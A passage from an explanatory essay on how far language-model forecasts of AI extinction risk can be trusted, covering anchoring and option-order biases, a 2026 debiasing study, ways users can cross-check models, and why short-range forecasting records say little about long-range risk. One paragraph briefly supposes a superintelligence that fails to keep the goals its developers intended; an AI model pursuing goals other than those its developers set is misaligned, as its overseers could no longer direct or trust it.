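Jev makes fast judgements, and a model that reasons at length might avoid many of these errors. The results therefore don't show how the best forecasting systems would behave, but they are a good reason to test those systems with unfamiliar wording.

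Telling a model to avoid bias may not work either. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models from 2024, which are much less capable than current ones. Warnings about bias greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option, but lowered accuracy by about 4% on problems involving anchors, sunk costs and similar influences. Altering the models' internal activity, which ordinary chatbot users can't do, worked better. It cut biased responses by 26–32%, although one model then did much worse on some other tests.

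Users can check a model as they would check themselves, by asking for the same estimate in several formats. Starting a new conversation for each question keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. Users can also reverse the order of any options and remove other people's estimates from the prompt.

Averaging a hundred answers from the same model mostly removes random variation. Any error the model learned in training will remain in the average. Models from different companies are a better check, but they have learned from much of the same human writing, including the same arguments about p(doom) and published figures. A model that answers 10% may be repeating a common estimate.

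#### Why a good record does not settle the question

Forecasting contests reward people and machines for finding out how often similar events happen, noticing relevant news and adjusting their forecasts by the right amount. Those skills work best when there are many similar events and the answer comes soon. In one public contest that compared superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts beat simple extrapolation when forecasting some political questions 25 years ahead, but were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less.

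Extinction from AI also depends on matters that the contests do not cover, such as whether a superintelligence would keep the goals its developers intended. Two AI systems could have identical records on 10,000 resolved questions, yet one could put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and the other at 10%. Their records would give no reason to prefer either figure. The same problem arises with people. In the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-range risk.

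A good forecasting record is useful for parts of the problem. Someone who has often been right about AI progress deserves extra weight when predicting how soon AI will be able to do a particular task, as does someone with a good political record when predicting whether governments will agree to limits. But if either of them says the resulting AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, that estimate should be judged by the argument for it rather than by the forecaster's record.
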